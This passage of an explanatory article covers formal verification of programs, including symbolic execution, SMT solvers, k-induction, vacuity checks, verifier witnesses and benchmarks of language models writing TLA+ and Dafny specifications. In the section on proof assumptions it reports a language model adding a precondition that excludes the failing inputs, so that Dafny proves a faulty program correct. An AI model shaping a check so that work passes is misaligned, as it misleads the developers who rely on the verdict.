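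Specula catches such repairs by also checking the formal model against invariants, statements that should hold in every state. One invariant requires any two servers to agree on every entry both have committed, and the faulty repair violated it. A violation can also come from a bug in the program or from a wrong invariant, so the agent has to try to reproduce the violation in the code.

### How well language models write formal models

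*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight open-weight language models translate 400 short Python programs into TLA+. Its benchmark, Model-Bench, counts a translation as runnable if the model checker TLC checks it without failure. State similarity is the share of states in a hand-corrected reference translation that also occur in the language model's version.

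With two worked examples in the prompt, the best language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced a runnable translation for 66.25% of the programs within three attempts, with an average state similarity of 49.55%. Without the examples, it still produced runnable translations for 61%, but the similarity was only 4.38%, so running without errors is weak evidence that a translation follows the program. The similarity score is also imperfect, since a faithful translation that takes different intermediate steps would score low.

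Many of the errors came from differences between Python and TLA+, which numbers list items from 1 instead of 0 and has no built-in sorting function. In one case the language model left out a call that converts text to lower case. Chen and colleagues also tried using fixed rules to rewrite the Python before translation as a single loop with a variable that records which block of code comes next. DeepSeek-V3's similarity rose to 68.54%, but the share of runnable translations fell to 56%. All eight language models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results probably understate what current ones can do.

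Real systems are harder. SysMoBench, by Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, uses eleven of them, ranging from a distributed queue of 175 lines to the leader election of the coordination service ZooKeeper, with 5,360 lines. It checks each formal model in four phases:

| Phase | Question |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Is it valid TLA+? |
| Runtime | Can TLC execute its actions without errors? |
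| Conformance | Does it allow the steps in logs of the real system? |
| Invariants | Does it satisfy the properties that the system should have? |

In the original tests, the language models did well on the spinlock but much worse on the database Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol servers use to agree on a shared log. Given the source code and a list of actions to include, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a formal model good enough for the conformance phase, where it matched 7.69% of the logged actions. Translating the code statement by statement raised that to 15.38%.

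When the team reran the benchmark in May 2026 with newer language models, most scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The SIGOPS article attributes much of the gap to the language models reciting textbooks. When asked for a formal model of Etcd, Claude had once reproduced the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. In ZooKeeper, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's formal model kept both, as many textbook examples do, so it could count votes that the real system had already discarded.

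Agents that can test and repair their work do much better. In July 2026, the team compared Specula with an ordinary coding agent on five other systems, including MongoDB. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the coding agent scored 70% on conformance by itself and 75% with the standard TLA+ tools. Specula scored 100% with the same model, but only 51% with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The same group built both the benchmark and the agent, and a perfect score covers only the recorded runs.

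Specula had to repair its first formal model for every one of the 48 systems the team used it on. Of the violations it then tried to reproduce in the real code, 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% were false alarms, which Specula used to correct the formal model or the invariants.

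## Getting a verdict: how a verifier proves or refutes the claim

Once the verifier has a property and a formal model, it describes a counterexample as an input that satisfies the premise and violates the conclusion, then searches for one. If the description contradicts itself, no counterexample exists, which proves the claim.

### Following each path with symbols

For code without loops, a verifier can build this description by *symbolic execution*, which runs the program on symbols instead of actual values. The verifier keeps two records, which *Countering the Path Explosion Problem in the Symbolic Execution of Hardware Designs* (2023) calls the symbolic store and the path condition. The symbolic store holds each variable's current value, written in terms of the inputs. The path condition describes the inputs that lead to the path being executed. It starts as "true", which excludes no inputs,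 and gains a constraint at every branch.

Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, use a small program as an example. In Python it would be:

```python
if x > y:
    z = x + 2
else:
    z = x * y
```

The claim is that *z* always ends up greater than *y*. Execution splits at the `if`. On one path, the path condition is *x* > *y* and the store records *z* as *x* + 2. On the other, the path condition is *x* ≤ *y* and *z* is *xy*. For each path, the tool adds the negated conclusion, *z* ≤ *y*, and checks whether all the constraints can hold at once. They can't on the first path, because *x* + 2 is greater than *x*, which is greater than *y*. On the second path, setting *x* and *y* to 1 makes *z* equal to 1, which satisfies every constraint, so the claim is false.

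If a claim has a premise, the premise joins the other constraints. The discount function has four paths, and the claim that orders of 100 or more always get a discount leads to four questions:

| Path condition | Discount | Can the amount be 100 or more and the discount 0 or less? |
|---|---|---|
| premium, amount > 100 | 20 | no, 20 is more than 0 |
| premium, amount ≤ 100 | 10 | no, 10 is more than 0 |
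| standard, amount > 100 | 10 | no, 10 is more than 0 |
| standard, amount ≤ 100 | 0 | yes, if the amount is exactly 100 |

In the last row, the premise requires an amount of at least 100 and the path condition allows at most 100, so the amount must be 100. A tester would have to think of trying that value, whereas a verifier derives it from the constraints.

Some paths are impossible. In an example from *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), one path requires the same input to be both at most 0 and greater than 1, so the tool drops it. But the number of possible paths can still grow exponentially. Thirty independent `if` statements in a row give 2<sup>30</sup> paths, more than a billion.

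Verifiers such as CBMC write one formula for the whole function instead of listing its paths. Each `if` becomes a choice between two results, and the choices are left to an SMT solver. This keeps the formula short, but the solver still has to account for every combination of choices.

### What the solver does

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are the rules for particular kinds of data, such as integers or arrays. A typical solver has two parts. The first works only with the logical structure of the formula. It assigns true or false to each comparison, such as "amount > 100", looking for a combination that makes the whole formula true. The second uses the rules of arithmetic to check whether any numbers fit that combination.

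If no numbers fit, the arithmetic part returns a set of comparisons that contradict each other, such as "amount > 100" and "amount < 50". The logical part then rules out every combination in which all of them are true and looks for another. This continues until the solver finds numbers that fit, which are the counterexample, or runs out of combinations, which means the claim is true.

Most current SMT solvers handle linear arithmetic with a version of the simplex algorithm. In *An Incremental Simplex Algorithm with Unsatisfiable Core Generation*, Marić, Spasić and Thiemann (2025) explain that this version is suitable because it can add constraints one at a time and withdraw them when the search backs up, and because it returns either values that satisfy the constraints or a minimal set of constraints that can't hold together. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that their version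 always finishes with a correct answer.

Each comparison in a formula can be true or false, so a formula with *n* comparisons has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Twenty comparisons give about a million, and sixty give more than 10<sup>18</sup>. If a solver finds that two comparisons cannot both be true, it can rule out a quarter of all combinations. Such contradictions let solvers handle many formulas with thousands of comparisons, but no known method is fast on every formula.

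A very short program can be hard to check. Suppose a function multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, and the claim is that the result never equals a certain 600-digit number. A counterexample would be a pair of factors of that number. A solver that always found such counterexamples quickly could break RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

Verification is harder if the integers have no size limit. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from sums and products of unknown integers, whether it has a solution. So a solver may run out of time or give up even on code without loops. Business rules rarely cause this problem because they mostly compare quantities with fixed thresholds.

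### The air-freight claim

Lin and colleagues' transport program switches on emergency routing if at least three of four conditions hold: the value is over 100,000, the deadline is under 24 hours, the cost is under 1,000, and the time is under 72 hours. The claim is that for an approved air route, the value and deadline conditions are enough to switch it on.

The cost condition can fail. Air freight has a base cost of 500, which the program multiplies by factors for weather and political risk. In a storm over a war zone, these factors are 3 and 4, so the route costs 6,000. The time condition depends on a base time, which is 8 hours for air, and a factor of at most 3.

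To refute the claim, the solver needs a shipment that satisfies the premise but leaves emergency routing off, which means that at most two conditions hold. Put another way, at least one condition must fail in every group of three:

- value, deadline or cost fails;
- value, deadline or time fails;
- value, cost or time fails;
- deadline, cost or time fails.

Under the premise, the value and deadline conditions hold. The first line then forces the cost condition to fail, and the second forces the time condition to fail. This combination also satisfies the other two lines. The logical part of the solver therefore finds only one possible combination, an air route that costs at least 1,000 and takes at least 72 hours.

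The arithmetic part then has these constraints on the time:

> time = 8 × factor  
> factor ≤ 3  
> time ≥ 72

The last constraint requires a factor of at least 9, but the second allows at most 3. The longest possible air route takes 8 × 3 = 24 hours. No other combinations remain, so the claim is true.

None of the three contradictory constraints involves the cost. The proof would still work if the program calculated costs differently, or if the formal model treated the cost as an opaque function that could return any value. It is easy to miss that the cost is irrelevant when reading the code, and some language models answered "no" after identifying that a route could cost 1,000 or more.

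The proof does depend on the base time. With a base time of 23 hours, the longest air route would take 69 hours and the claim would still be true. Here is a constructed variant, which is not part of the benchmark, with a base time of 24 hours. It also assumes that a storm triples the flight time. The constraints now have a solution, because 24 × 3 is exactly 72, and "less than 72" is false for 72. One counterexample is standard cargo on a flight through a storm to a war zone:

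| Condition | This shipment | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 150,000 | yes |
| Deadline | 20 hours | yes |
| Cost | 500 × 3 × 4 = 6,000 | no |
| Time | 24 × 3 = 72 hours | no |

The shipment satisfies the premise only if its route is also approved. For standard cargo, the program rejects an air route only when there is a hurricane and either a war zone or sanctions. It would therefore approve this route, and emergency routing would stay off.

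The company could easily make the claim true again by changing the time condition to "72 hours or less", which would change the program's behaviour. It could instead leave the program alone and weaken the claim by adding to the premise that the route costs less than 1,000 or takes less than 72 hours.

### Dividing the inputs into regions

Some questions, such as "when does emergency routing switch on?", need more than a yes-or-no verdict. For those, ImandraX offers *region decomposition*, which divides the possible inputs into regions on which the function behaves uniformly. Each region has a list of constraints, a formula for the result, and usually an example input. According to Imandra, the regions normally don't overlap, and together they cover every input. The list of regions therefore amounts to a rewritten version of the function, and ImandraX proves that it behaves like the original.

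Imandra's tutorial has a function that is short but surprisingly hard to read. In Python, it would be:

```python
def g(x):
    return 9 if x > 22 else 100 + x

def f(x):
    if x > 99: return 100
    elif 23 < x < 70: return 89 + x
    elif x > 20: return g(x) + 20
    elif x > -2: return 103
    else: return 99
```

Working through the branches for whole numbers gives seven ranges:

| Input | Result |
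|---|---|
| 100 or more | 100 |
| 70 to 99 | 29 |
| 24 to 69 | *x* + 89 |
| 23 | 29 |
| 21 to 22 | *x* + 120 |
| −1 to 20 | 103 |
| −2 or less | 99 |

The input 23 is the only value in its range. It just misses the second branch and then falls on the other side of the threshold in `g`, so the results for 22, 23 and 24 are 142, 29 and 113. Someone reading `f` alone would have no reason to test 23.

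A *side condition* restricts the analysis to inputs of interest. With the side condition *x* > 23, only the first three rows remain. Another way to check a conditional claim is to use its premise as the side condition and see whether the conclusion holds in every remaining region. If the conclusion fails in some regions, the constraints of those regions describe all the counterexamples, whereas a solver normally returns just one.

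Regions also help determine which conditions are necessary. ImandraX can merge regions that have the same result, such as 23 and 70 to 99 above. For a function that returns true or false, merging gives the necessary and sufficient condition for it to return "true". Lin and colleagues asked when the transport program can reject standard cargo by air, and the decomposition gave only the two hurricane cases.

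The number of regions grows quickly as conditions combine. For sea transport, three risk levels (tensions, sanctions and war), five kinds of weather and four types of cargo make 60 combinations. ImandraX found 117 regions because thresholds split some combinations further. One region contains hazardous cargo in clear weather under sanctions, with a deadline of at most 23 hours and a value of at least 100,001. Emergency routing is on in that region, but a shipment with a value of 100,000 or less falls in another region, where emergency routing is off.

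These counts depend partly on how the code is written. The regions follow the program's branches, so two functions that always return the same results can have different numbers of regions. The function `f` has seven ranges but only six different results.

A *basis* is a set of functions that ImandraX does not look inside, which keeps the number of regions down. The tutorial defines a function that compares two dates by year, month, day, hour, minute and second. The first date can be earlier or later at any of the six levels, or the dates can be equal, which makes 13 regions. A second function ranks one transaction above another if its value is more than twice as large, and otherwise compares their dates. It has 14 regions, but only 2 if the date comparison is in the basis, and in one of those the result is whatever the date comparison returns.

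Hiding a function also hides its mistakes. The date comparison should return "true" only if the first date is earlier, but it also returns "true" for equal dates. The tutorial's text lists 12 regions, one for each way two dates can differ, and leaves out the region where the dates are equal, which contains the mistake.

Lin and colleagues applied region decomposition to the London Stock Exchange's trading fees, which are rates in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Hidden orders pay an extra 0.25 basis points. A minimum charge can replace the calculated fee unless the rate is negative, which makes it a rebate. Hidden and visible orders can therefore each result in a rebate, the calculated fee or the minimum charge, which gives the six regions that ImandraX found.

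The boundary between two regions can be useful in itself. At the standard rate of 0.45 basis points with a minimum of 11p, the minimum applies to trades below £2,444.44. A trade of £1,000 costs 11p instead of 4.5p, about 2.4 times the fee at the standard rate. Lin and colleagues write "24 times" because they misplaced a decimal point when they converted the fee back into a rate. ImandraX did not catch this error because it checks the formal model, not the prose describing it.

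### Loops and bounded model checking

A loop creates a separate path for every number of times it can run. Li and colleagues note that KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, would never finish exploring a loop with no fixed limit. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains that such tools therefore usually stop after a set number of iterations.

*Bounded model checking* checks the claim only up to a chosen number of loop iterations, *k*. The verifier replaces the loop with *k* copies of its body, each inside an `if` that checks whether the loop would still be running. It can then turn the loop-free code into a formula as before. For the netting engine, which adds up payments between banks, three copies cover every list of up to three trades, whatever the banks and amounts. If the solver finds a list whose positions don't add up to zero, the claim is false. If it finds none, the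 claim holds for lists of up to three trades, but longer lists remain unchecked.

Sometimes a bounded check is a complete proof. After the last copy of the loop body, the verifier can add a test of whether the loop could continue. If it never can, the copies cover every possible run. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to a verifier for C, gives an example of a loop that runs only while *x* is greater than 0 and less than 3. Two complete rounds are enough to prove the program safe. This works for loops over the days of a week or the four sides of a box, but not for a loop over a list of trades with no maximum length.

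When the number of rounds has no limit, bounded model checking can refute a claim but can't prove it, as *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) points out. Still, more than half of the verifiers in the 2014 Competition on Software Verification used it. Many bugs show up within a few rounds, and a verifier that raises *k* one step at a time finds the shortest counterexample first, which is usually the easiest to understand.

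Some bugs appear only after many rounds. If a dispatch system counts shipments in an 8-bit number, the counter goes from 255 back to 0 at the 256th shipment. A search limited to 100 shipments misses this bug. Raising the limit to 300 would include it, but the formula would be three times as long, and the solver might not finish.

### Induction and invariants

A verifier can use induction to prove that a statement holds after any number of rounds. It checks that the statement is true at the start, and that if it is true before one round, it is still true afterwards. The second check covers a single round, so the solver only has to handle loop-free code. The zero-sum argument for the netting loop was a proof of this kind.

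A true claim can fail the second check. Suppose a shipping company rotates three drivers, and nobody should be on duty two days in a row:

```python
today, tomorrow, later = "Ann", "Ben", "Cem"
while True:
    assert today != tomorrow
    today, tomorrow, later = tomorrow, later, today
```

The claim is true, since the three names rotate in a fixed order. But the solver has to consider every state in which the claim holds, including one with Ann today, Ben tomorrow and Ben again later. One round later, Ben is on duty both today and tomorrow. The program can never reach the first state, but the claim alone doesn't exclude it, so the verifier has found neither a proof nor a bug.

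One remedy is to prove a stronger statement. "All three drivers are different" is true at the start, every round preserves it, and it implies the original claim. An invariant that passes both checks on its own is called *inductive*, and finding one is often the hardest part of a proof about a loop. People can write invariants, algorithms can search for them, and language models can suggest them. A bad suggestion does no harm, because the verifier checks each invariant before using it.

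The other remedy is *k-induction*, which assumes that the claim has held for *k* states in a row. The first *k* states of the program then need a separate check. For the drivers, the solver can still find a problem when *k* is 1 or 2, but not when it is 3:

| *k* | A sequence that satisfies the claim *k* times and then violates it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben, Ben → Ben, Ben, Ann |
| 2 | Ann, Ben, Ann → Ben, Ann, Ann → Ann, Ann, Ben |
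| 3 | none |

Three consecutive states include a comparison of every pair of drivers, so all three drivers must be different. The program's first three states also satisfy the claim, which completes the proof without anyone having to think of the stronger statement.

According to *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017), Sheeran and colleagues proposed the first version of this method. Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)*, describe it as three checks that the verifier repeats with a growing *k*:

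| Check | Question | Verdict if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | Is there a counterexample within *k* rounds? | the claim is false |
| Forward condition | Do all loops finish within *k* rounds, with the claim true throughout? | the claim is true |
| Inductive step | If the claim holds for *k* rounds, must it hold after the next? | the claim is true, given a clean base case |

A larger *k* doesn't always help. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and increases by 2 each round, and the claim is that it never equals 1,001. The claim is true because the counter is always even. But for every *k*, the solver can start from the odd number 1,001 − 2*k*, satisfy the claim for *k* consecutive values, and then reach 1,001. Adding the invariant "the counter is even" makes the claim provable with *k* = 1.

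Verifiers therefore combine the two remedies. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* describes a system that looks for invariants while it attempts the proof. It starts with weak invariants that take little computation, and each new attempt uses the best ones found so far. According to the CPAchecker guide, this is more effective than k-induction alone. CPAchecker can also extract invariants from bounded checks. When a check finds no counterexample, the reason the solver found none may also apply to later rounds.

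ImandraX applies the same principles to recursive functions instead of loops. It can unfold a function a limited number of times to look for a counterexample, or attempt a proof by induction that covers lists of any length.

### An order that expires too soon

Lin and colleagues also checked a system in which the bug depends on the timing of two events. During an *auction call*, a stock exchange collects orders without executing them. It then matches them all at once in the *uncrossing*. A trader can give an order an expiry time. Under the London Stock Exchange's *Guide to the Trading System*, an order whose expiry time passes during an auction call stays in place until the uncrossing is complete, so it can still take part.

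Imandra wrote a small program based on this rule. On each clock tick, the program advances the time by 1, then checks whether the order should expire, then checks whether the auction should end. To protect the order, the program moves the order's expiry time to at least one tick after the scheduled end of the auction.

The auction also continues for an extension period if market orders, which have no price limit, are still waiting.

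The property was that no tick contains both the uncrossing and the expiry of an order. ImandraX refuted it with a sequence of two ticks. At the start, the time is 2699, and the auction is due to end and the order to expire at 2700. Market orders are waiting, and the extension period is 1.

| Time | Should the order expire? | Should the auction end? |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | No. The program has moved its expiry to 2701. | No. Market orders are waiting, so the auction continues until 2701. |
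| 2701 | Yes. | Yes. The extension is over. |

The program checks for expiry first, so it removes the order just before the uncrossing it should have been included in. If no market orders were waiting, the auction would end at 2700 and the order would expire at 2701, as intended. The protection fails because it uses the scheduled end of the auction instead of the actual end. The bug is in Imandra's program, and the case isn't evidence of a fault in the exchange's own system.

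Two ticks were enough because the search could start from any valid state, one where all scheduled events lie in the future and all durations are positive. A run from time 0 would have needed 2,701 ticks, and the Python version of the check looks at no more than five messages by default. Starting from an arbitrary valid state carries the same risk as induction, since the program might never reach that state. Here it can, for instance if a trader places the order before the auction call begins.

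The property is weaker than the exchange's rule. If the extension period is 2 instead of 1, the same order still expires at 2701, but the auction ends at 2702. The two events no longer coincide, so this run satisfies the property even though the order has again missed the uncrossing. A property closer to the rule, that no order expires in a tick that begins during an auction call, would catch both cases.

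One possible repair is to skip the expiry check during an auction call. Orders can then expire only in ticks that begin in normal trading. Since an uncrossing can happen only in a tick that begins in an auction call, no order can expire in the same tick as an uncrossing, however long the system runs or the extension lasts.

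## Reading the verdict: proofs, counterexamples and no answer

Verifiers word their results differently, but a run ends in one of five ways:

| Outcome | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | the property holds for every input of the formal model that meets the assumptions | whether the property, the formal model and the assumptions fit the real question |
| Clean bounded run | no counterexample exists within the chosen number of rounds | all longer runs |
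| Counterexample | the property fails in the formal model | whether the program fails too, on an input that matters |
| Failed proof | the verifier did not find a proof | whether the claim is true |
| Timeout | nothing | whether the claim is true |

A clean bounded run is easy to mistake for a proof because both report no counterexample. The auction check, for example, has a default limit of five messages, so a clean result would not cover a sixth. Anyone given a "verified" result should ask whether the run had a bound.

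### The assumptions behind a proof

Lahiri compared the Dafny route's verdicts with the benchmark's labels and found 11 disagreements, 10 of which were due to preconditions.

One faulty program reads a string of bracket groups separated by spaces. It fails on an empty string and on strings with an extra space at the start, at the end or between groups. The task description doesn't mention such strings, but the language model added a precondition that excludes all of them. Dafny then proved the program correct. The proof is valid, but it covers only strings that meet the precondition, and Lahiri counts the verdict as wrong.

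In another case, a sorting program failed only on lists with negative numbers, and the language model again excluded the failing inputs with a precondition. This time the task description said that the numbers are non-negative, so the proof was right. The benchmark's label was wrong because someone had added a test with a negative number. The verifier treats this precondition and the earlier one alike, so a person has to compare each with the task description.

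It therefore helps to read the assumptions before the verdict. They include preconditions, axioms about library calls, and input types. For each one, somebody should be able to say what guarantees it in the running system. If nothing does, we can delete the assumption and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the assumption was unnecessary.

### When the verifier finds no proof

Lahiri shows how little a failed proof means with a function that adds 1 to every number in a list and takes the average:

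```python
def shifted_mean(l):
    return sum(x + 1 for x in l) / len(l)
```

The claim is that for any non-empty list of exact fractions, the result is the ordinary average plus 1. This is true, since adding 1 to each of *n* numbers adds *n* to their sum. But Dafny completes the proof only after someone writes out two steps as lemmas, which it also checks. One is an induction over the list. The other is that (*a* + *n*)/*n* equals *a*/*n* + 1, which Dafny doesn't prove automatically when *n* is unknown.

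Suppose the programmer had written `(sum(l) + 1) / len(l)`, which adds 1 only once. Dafny can't prove the claim for this version either, so the proof fails both for the faulty program and for the correct program without its lemmas.

To establish the bug, Lahiri's pipeline uses a language model to generate a candidate failing input, here the list 0, 0, and Dafny to prove that the result on that input is wrong. The faulty function returns 1/2 instead of 1, so this proof succeeds. After a failed proof, the next step is to look for both a counterexample and a missing lemma or invariant, without presuming which exists.

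A timeout is even less informative, because it depends on the time limit and the computer as well as the claim. More time, a simpler formal model or a different verifier may still produce a verdict.

### Proofs about cases that never occur

The freight program rejects every air route in a hurricane under sanctions. Consider two claims about it:

- Every approved air route in a hurricane under sanctions gets emergency routing.
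- No approved air route in a hurricane under sanctions gets emergency routing.

A verifier will prove both claims, because no such route exists and so both are vacuously true. Someone who checked only the first might conclude that the program handles these emergencies well.

Two standard checks catch this. One asks whether any input satisfies the premise. The other replaces the conclusion with "false" and tries the proof again, which should now fail. In ImandraX they could look like this, where `premise` stands for the "if" part of the claim:

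```ocaml
instance (fun r -> premise r)

lemma should_fail r = premise r ==> false
```

For the hurricane claims, `instance` finds no route and ImandraX proves `should_fail`, and either result reveals the problem. The `instance` check is stronger when it succeeds, because an example route proves that the premise is possible, whereas a failed proof of "false" may only mean that the verifier missed a contradiction.

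Lahiri's pipeline applies the second check to its refutations. It adds the suggested failing input to the proof as a precondition. If that precondition contradicted another one, Dafny could "prove" any program wrong, so the pipeline accepts a refutation only if Dafny fails to prove "false" from the same preconditions.

An assertion that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement holds in any system that never sends a request. Such vacuous passes are well known in chip design. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described them in 2001 and gave an efficient procedure for detecting them, and this check has since become standard in commercial tools. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites Beer and colleagues' experience that about 20% of properties pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design.

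Beer and colleagues' definition covers more than impossible premises. A claim is vacuous in one of its parts if we can replace that part with anything and the claim stays true. For example, many orders satisfy the premise of "premium customers who spend over 100 always get a discount", but the amount makes no difference because premium customers get at least 10% off any order. To test a condition in the premise, we delete it and run the proof again. The discount proof still succeeds without the spending condition, so it doesn't show whether the threshold of 100 works. In the air-freight claim about valuable, urgent cargo, deleting either the value or the deadline condition makes the proof fail, so both conditions matter.

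Not every such finding points to a bug. The discount claim, for example, is only weaker than it could be. Beer and colleagues reported that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes later studies in which users did not regard every detected case as a problem. An impossible premise is always worth investigating, while an irrelevant condition matters mainly if the claim was meant to test it.

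### Replaying a counterexample

A verifier's counterexample is an input to the formal model, and the surest way to interpret it is to run the real program on it. The run should confirm that the program accepts the input, the premise holds and the conclusion fails.

The netting engine of Lin and colleagues is a good example of what a replay can turn up. Besides the zero-sum rule, the engine should satisfy "netting efficiency", meaning that netting never increases the total exposure. Slightly shortened, the printed check is:

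```python
gross = sum(t.amount for t in trades)
total = sum(abs(p) for p in pos.values())
assert total <= gross
```

The counterexample is a single trade with an amount of −10,834, in which the payer and the receiver have the same empty name. Lin and colleagues explain the violation in their text, but the printed code gives different numbers:

| | Explanation in the text | Printed code |
|---|---|---|
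| Exposure after netting | 10,834 + 10,834 = 21,668 | 0 |
| Gross exposure | 10,834 | −10,834 |
| Is the first at most the second? | no | no |

Both parties share one entry in the dictionary. The code first subtracts −10,834 from that entry, giving 10,834, and then adds −10,834, returning it to 0. The check fails because 0 is greater than −10,834. The figure of 21,668 in the text would require two different parties, and the text's gross exposure is an absolute value, which the code never computes.

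The printed program would raise an error earlier, when it creates the trade, because its constructor rejects negative amounts and trades between a party and itself. The printed version may already contain part of the repair, although it still uses `float`, which Lin and colleagues replaced.

More seriously, the printed check fails on an ordinary, valid payment. If A pays B 100, the positions are −100 and 100, so the exposure after netting is 200, but the gross exposure is only 100. Lin and colleagues report a proof of netting efficiency for the corrected engine, but that proof can't be about the printed check. A version that counts each trade once for the payer and once for the receiver would be true, because the gross exposure would then be 200.

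Sometimes a counterexample replays successfully even though the program does what it was meant to do. Lahiri's pipeline refuted six programs that the benchmark labels as correct, and all six counterexamples reproduce in Python. One program counts vowels, and its postcondition converts the text to lower case before counting. Python's lower-case version of the Turkish capital İ begins with an ordinary *i*, so the postcondition requires a count of one, but the program returns zero. This is a bug if the program was meant to handle Turkish. If it wasn't, the specification is missing a precondition that the text contains only ASCII characters.

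A replay can also fail although the counterexample is genuine. Strejček, in *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp*, gives a C program that calls `h` twice:

```c
int g = 0;
int f1() { g = 2 * g; return 5; }
int f2() { g++; return 7; }
int h()  { return f1() + f2(); }
```

C doesn't specify whether `f1` or `f2` runs first. Calling `f1` first both times leaves `g` at 3, and calling `f2` first both times leaves it at 6. Mixed orders give 4 or 5. A verifier can correctly refute the claim that `g` never ends at 4, but the violation will never appear when the program runs if the compiler always uses the same order. Thread timing causes the same difficulty. For such programs, the replay has to reproduce the order of events as well as the inputs.

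When running the program isn't practical, for instance because a device driver needs particular hardware, a reader can follow the counterexample through the source code by hand and look for a step that the real program couldn't take. For example, a library function may return an impossible value because the formal model doesn't specify what the function does.

### The explanation is not part of the proof

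In the netting example, the verdict was right for the printed check, but the explanation was wrong. Lin and colleagues make a similar slip in their account of the stock exchange fees, where they give 11p on a £1,000 trade as 11 basis points instead of 1.1.

Neither calculation involved ImandraX. A person or a language model describes ImandraX's results in English, and that description can contain the wrong numbers, name the wrong cause or make the claim sound broader than it is. Lahiri's design ends with a step that turns a formal proof into an explanation in the developer's own terms, but he has not built or tested this step. He notes that judging such explanations would take a careful user study.

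A reader who relies on a formal result should therefore check the property and the tool's own output. Numbers that appear only in the surrounding text need checking like any other arithmetic.

### Verifiers have bugs too

A verifier is a large program, and its verdicts are sometimes wrong. The best evidence comes from SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, which runs verifiers on programs with known answers. Strejček, one of its organisers, counts 72 verifiers that took part in the Overall category between 2018 and 2023, of which only 6 gave no wrong results. In 2024, 2 out of 17 gave no wrong results.

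These counts sound worse than they are, because a single mistake among thousands of tasks can spoil a verifier's record. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition used 36,402 tasks for C alone. Still, the counts show that a "proved" result from a respected tool can be wrong.

The scoring punishes wrong verdicts heavily:

| Verdict | If right | If wrong |
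|---|---|---|
| The program satisfies the property | +2 | −32 |
| The program violates the property | +1 | −16 |

A verifier gets no points for an unsolved task. One wrong verdict cancels 16 right ones of the same kind, so answering raises the verifier's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 16 in 17, or about 94%. Some verifiers still finish below zero, such as CSeq, which scored −12,677 points in one group of categories in 2026.

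The solvers that verifiers rely on can also be wrong. After the 2025 CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers that handle a kind of logical formula many verifiers produce, the organisers reported that the solvers had disagreed on some problems, and the right answers had to be worked out afterwards. Running a second, independent verifier is an easy way to expose such errors, though two tools that share a solver may also share its bugs.

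### Witnesses and certificates

A better safeguard is to have the verifier produce evidence that another program can check. For example, a program that reports that a large number is not prime can also print two factors, and anyone can multiply them to check the result without knowing how the program found them. *Non-termination Witnesses and Their Validation*, by Ádám, Ayaziová and colleagues, traces the use of this idea in software verification to 2013. The evidence is called a *witness*, and the tool that checks it is called a *validator*.

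Strejček illustrates both kinds of witness with a program that reads up to 255 numbers between 0 and 255 and adds them up. The claim is that the total is never smaller than the last number read. This is false if the program stores the total in 8 bits. A *violation witness* can specify the inputs 224 and then 63. Their sum is 287, which wraps around to 31, and 31 is less than 63.

If the program stores the total in 32 bits, the claim is true. A *correctness witness* supplies the invariant that after *i* numbers, the total is at most 255 × *i*, and *i* is at most 255. The total therefore never exceeds 65,025 and can't wrap around. The validator still has to prove that the invariant holds and that the claim follows from it, but it doesn't have to find the invariant.

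Where SV-COMP's rules require a witness, a correct verdict earns points only if a validator confirms the witness. A verifier gets 15 minutes, while a validator gets 90 seconds for a violation witness and, since 2026, 5 minutes for a correctness witness, down from 15. Beyer and Strejček hope the shorter limit will push developers to produce witnesses that are easy to check.

The system has gaps, mostly in checking proofs. For C programs, the 2026 competition had no correctness witnesses for memory safety or for its categories on arrays, floating-point numbers and heap data. In those areas, a "true" verdict counted as correct if it matched the expected answer, without any check of the reasoning.

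Validators are also not fully independent checks. The validator described in *CPAchecker 4.0 as Witness Validator* (Beyer and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2025) runs CPAchecker's own verification methods with the witness as extra information, so a bug in those methods could affect both the verdict and its confirmation. Ádám and colleagues found that two verifiers left out a required element from their witnesses for endless loops, and that some validators accepted those witnesses anyway.

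SMT solvers can provide a *proof certificate* when they report that no counterexample exists. For the air-freight claim, the certificate could be a single step that multiplies the factor's limit of 3 by the base time of 8 hours to get time ≤ 24, which contradicts time ≥ 72. A checker only has to multiply, substitute and compare, so it can be far smaller than the solver and much easier to get right. The certificate for a long proof lists many such steps, which the checker goes through one by one.

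Marić and colleagues instead proved their simplex algorithm itself correct, which makes it unnecessary to check each answer. Both approaches protect against errors in the solving, but neither would detect an error in the verifier's translation of the program into a formula. A certificate therefore doesn't replace testing the formal model against the program.

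## Asking a language model instead: results on a benchmark of such questions

Writing a property, building a formal model and checking the verdict take skill and time, while asking a language model about a program takes a minute. To measure how accurate language models' answers are, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called code-logic-bench, which is the source of the air-freight claim.

### Fifty programs, three questions each

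Lin and colleagues created the benchmark's 50 Python programs, which are based on real systems such as a nuclear reactor's safety controls, a warehouse full of robots, and the handshake that sets up a secure web connection. Each program is a state machine, which stores its current state and has a function that computes the next one. Many contain traps, such as a special condition that overrides the normal rule except in certain subcases, or a gap between two thresholds. If one rule covers readings below 80 and another covers readings above 80, a reading of exactly 80 falls under neither, so the program uses its default.

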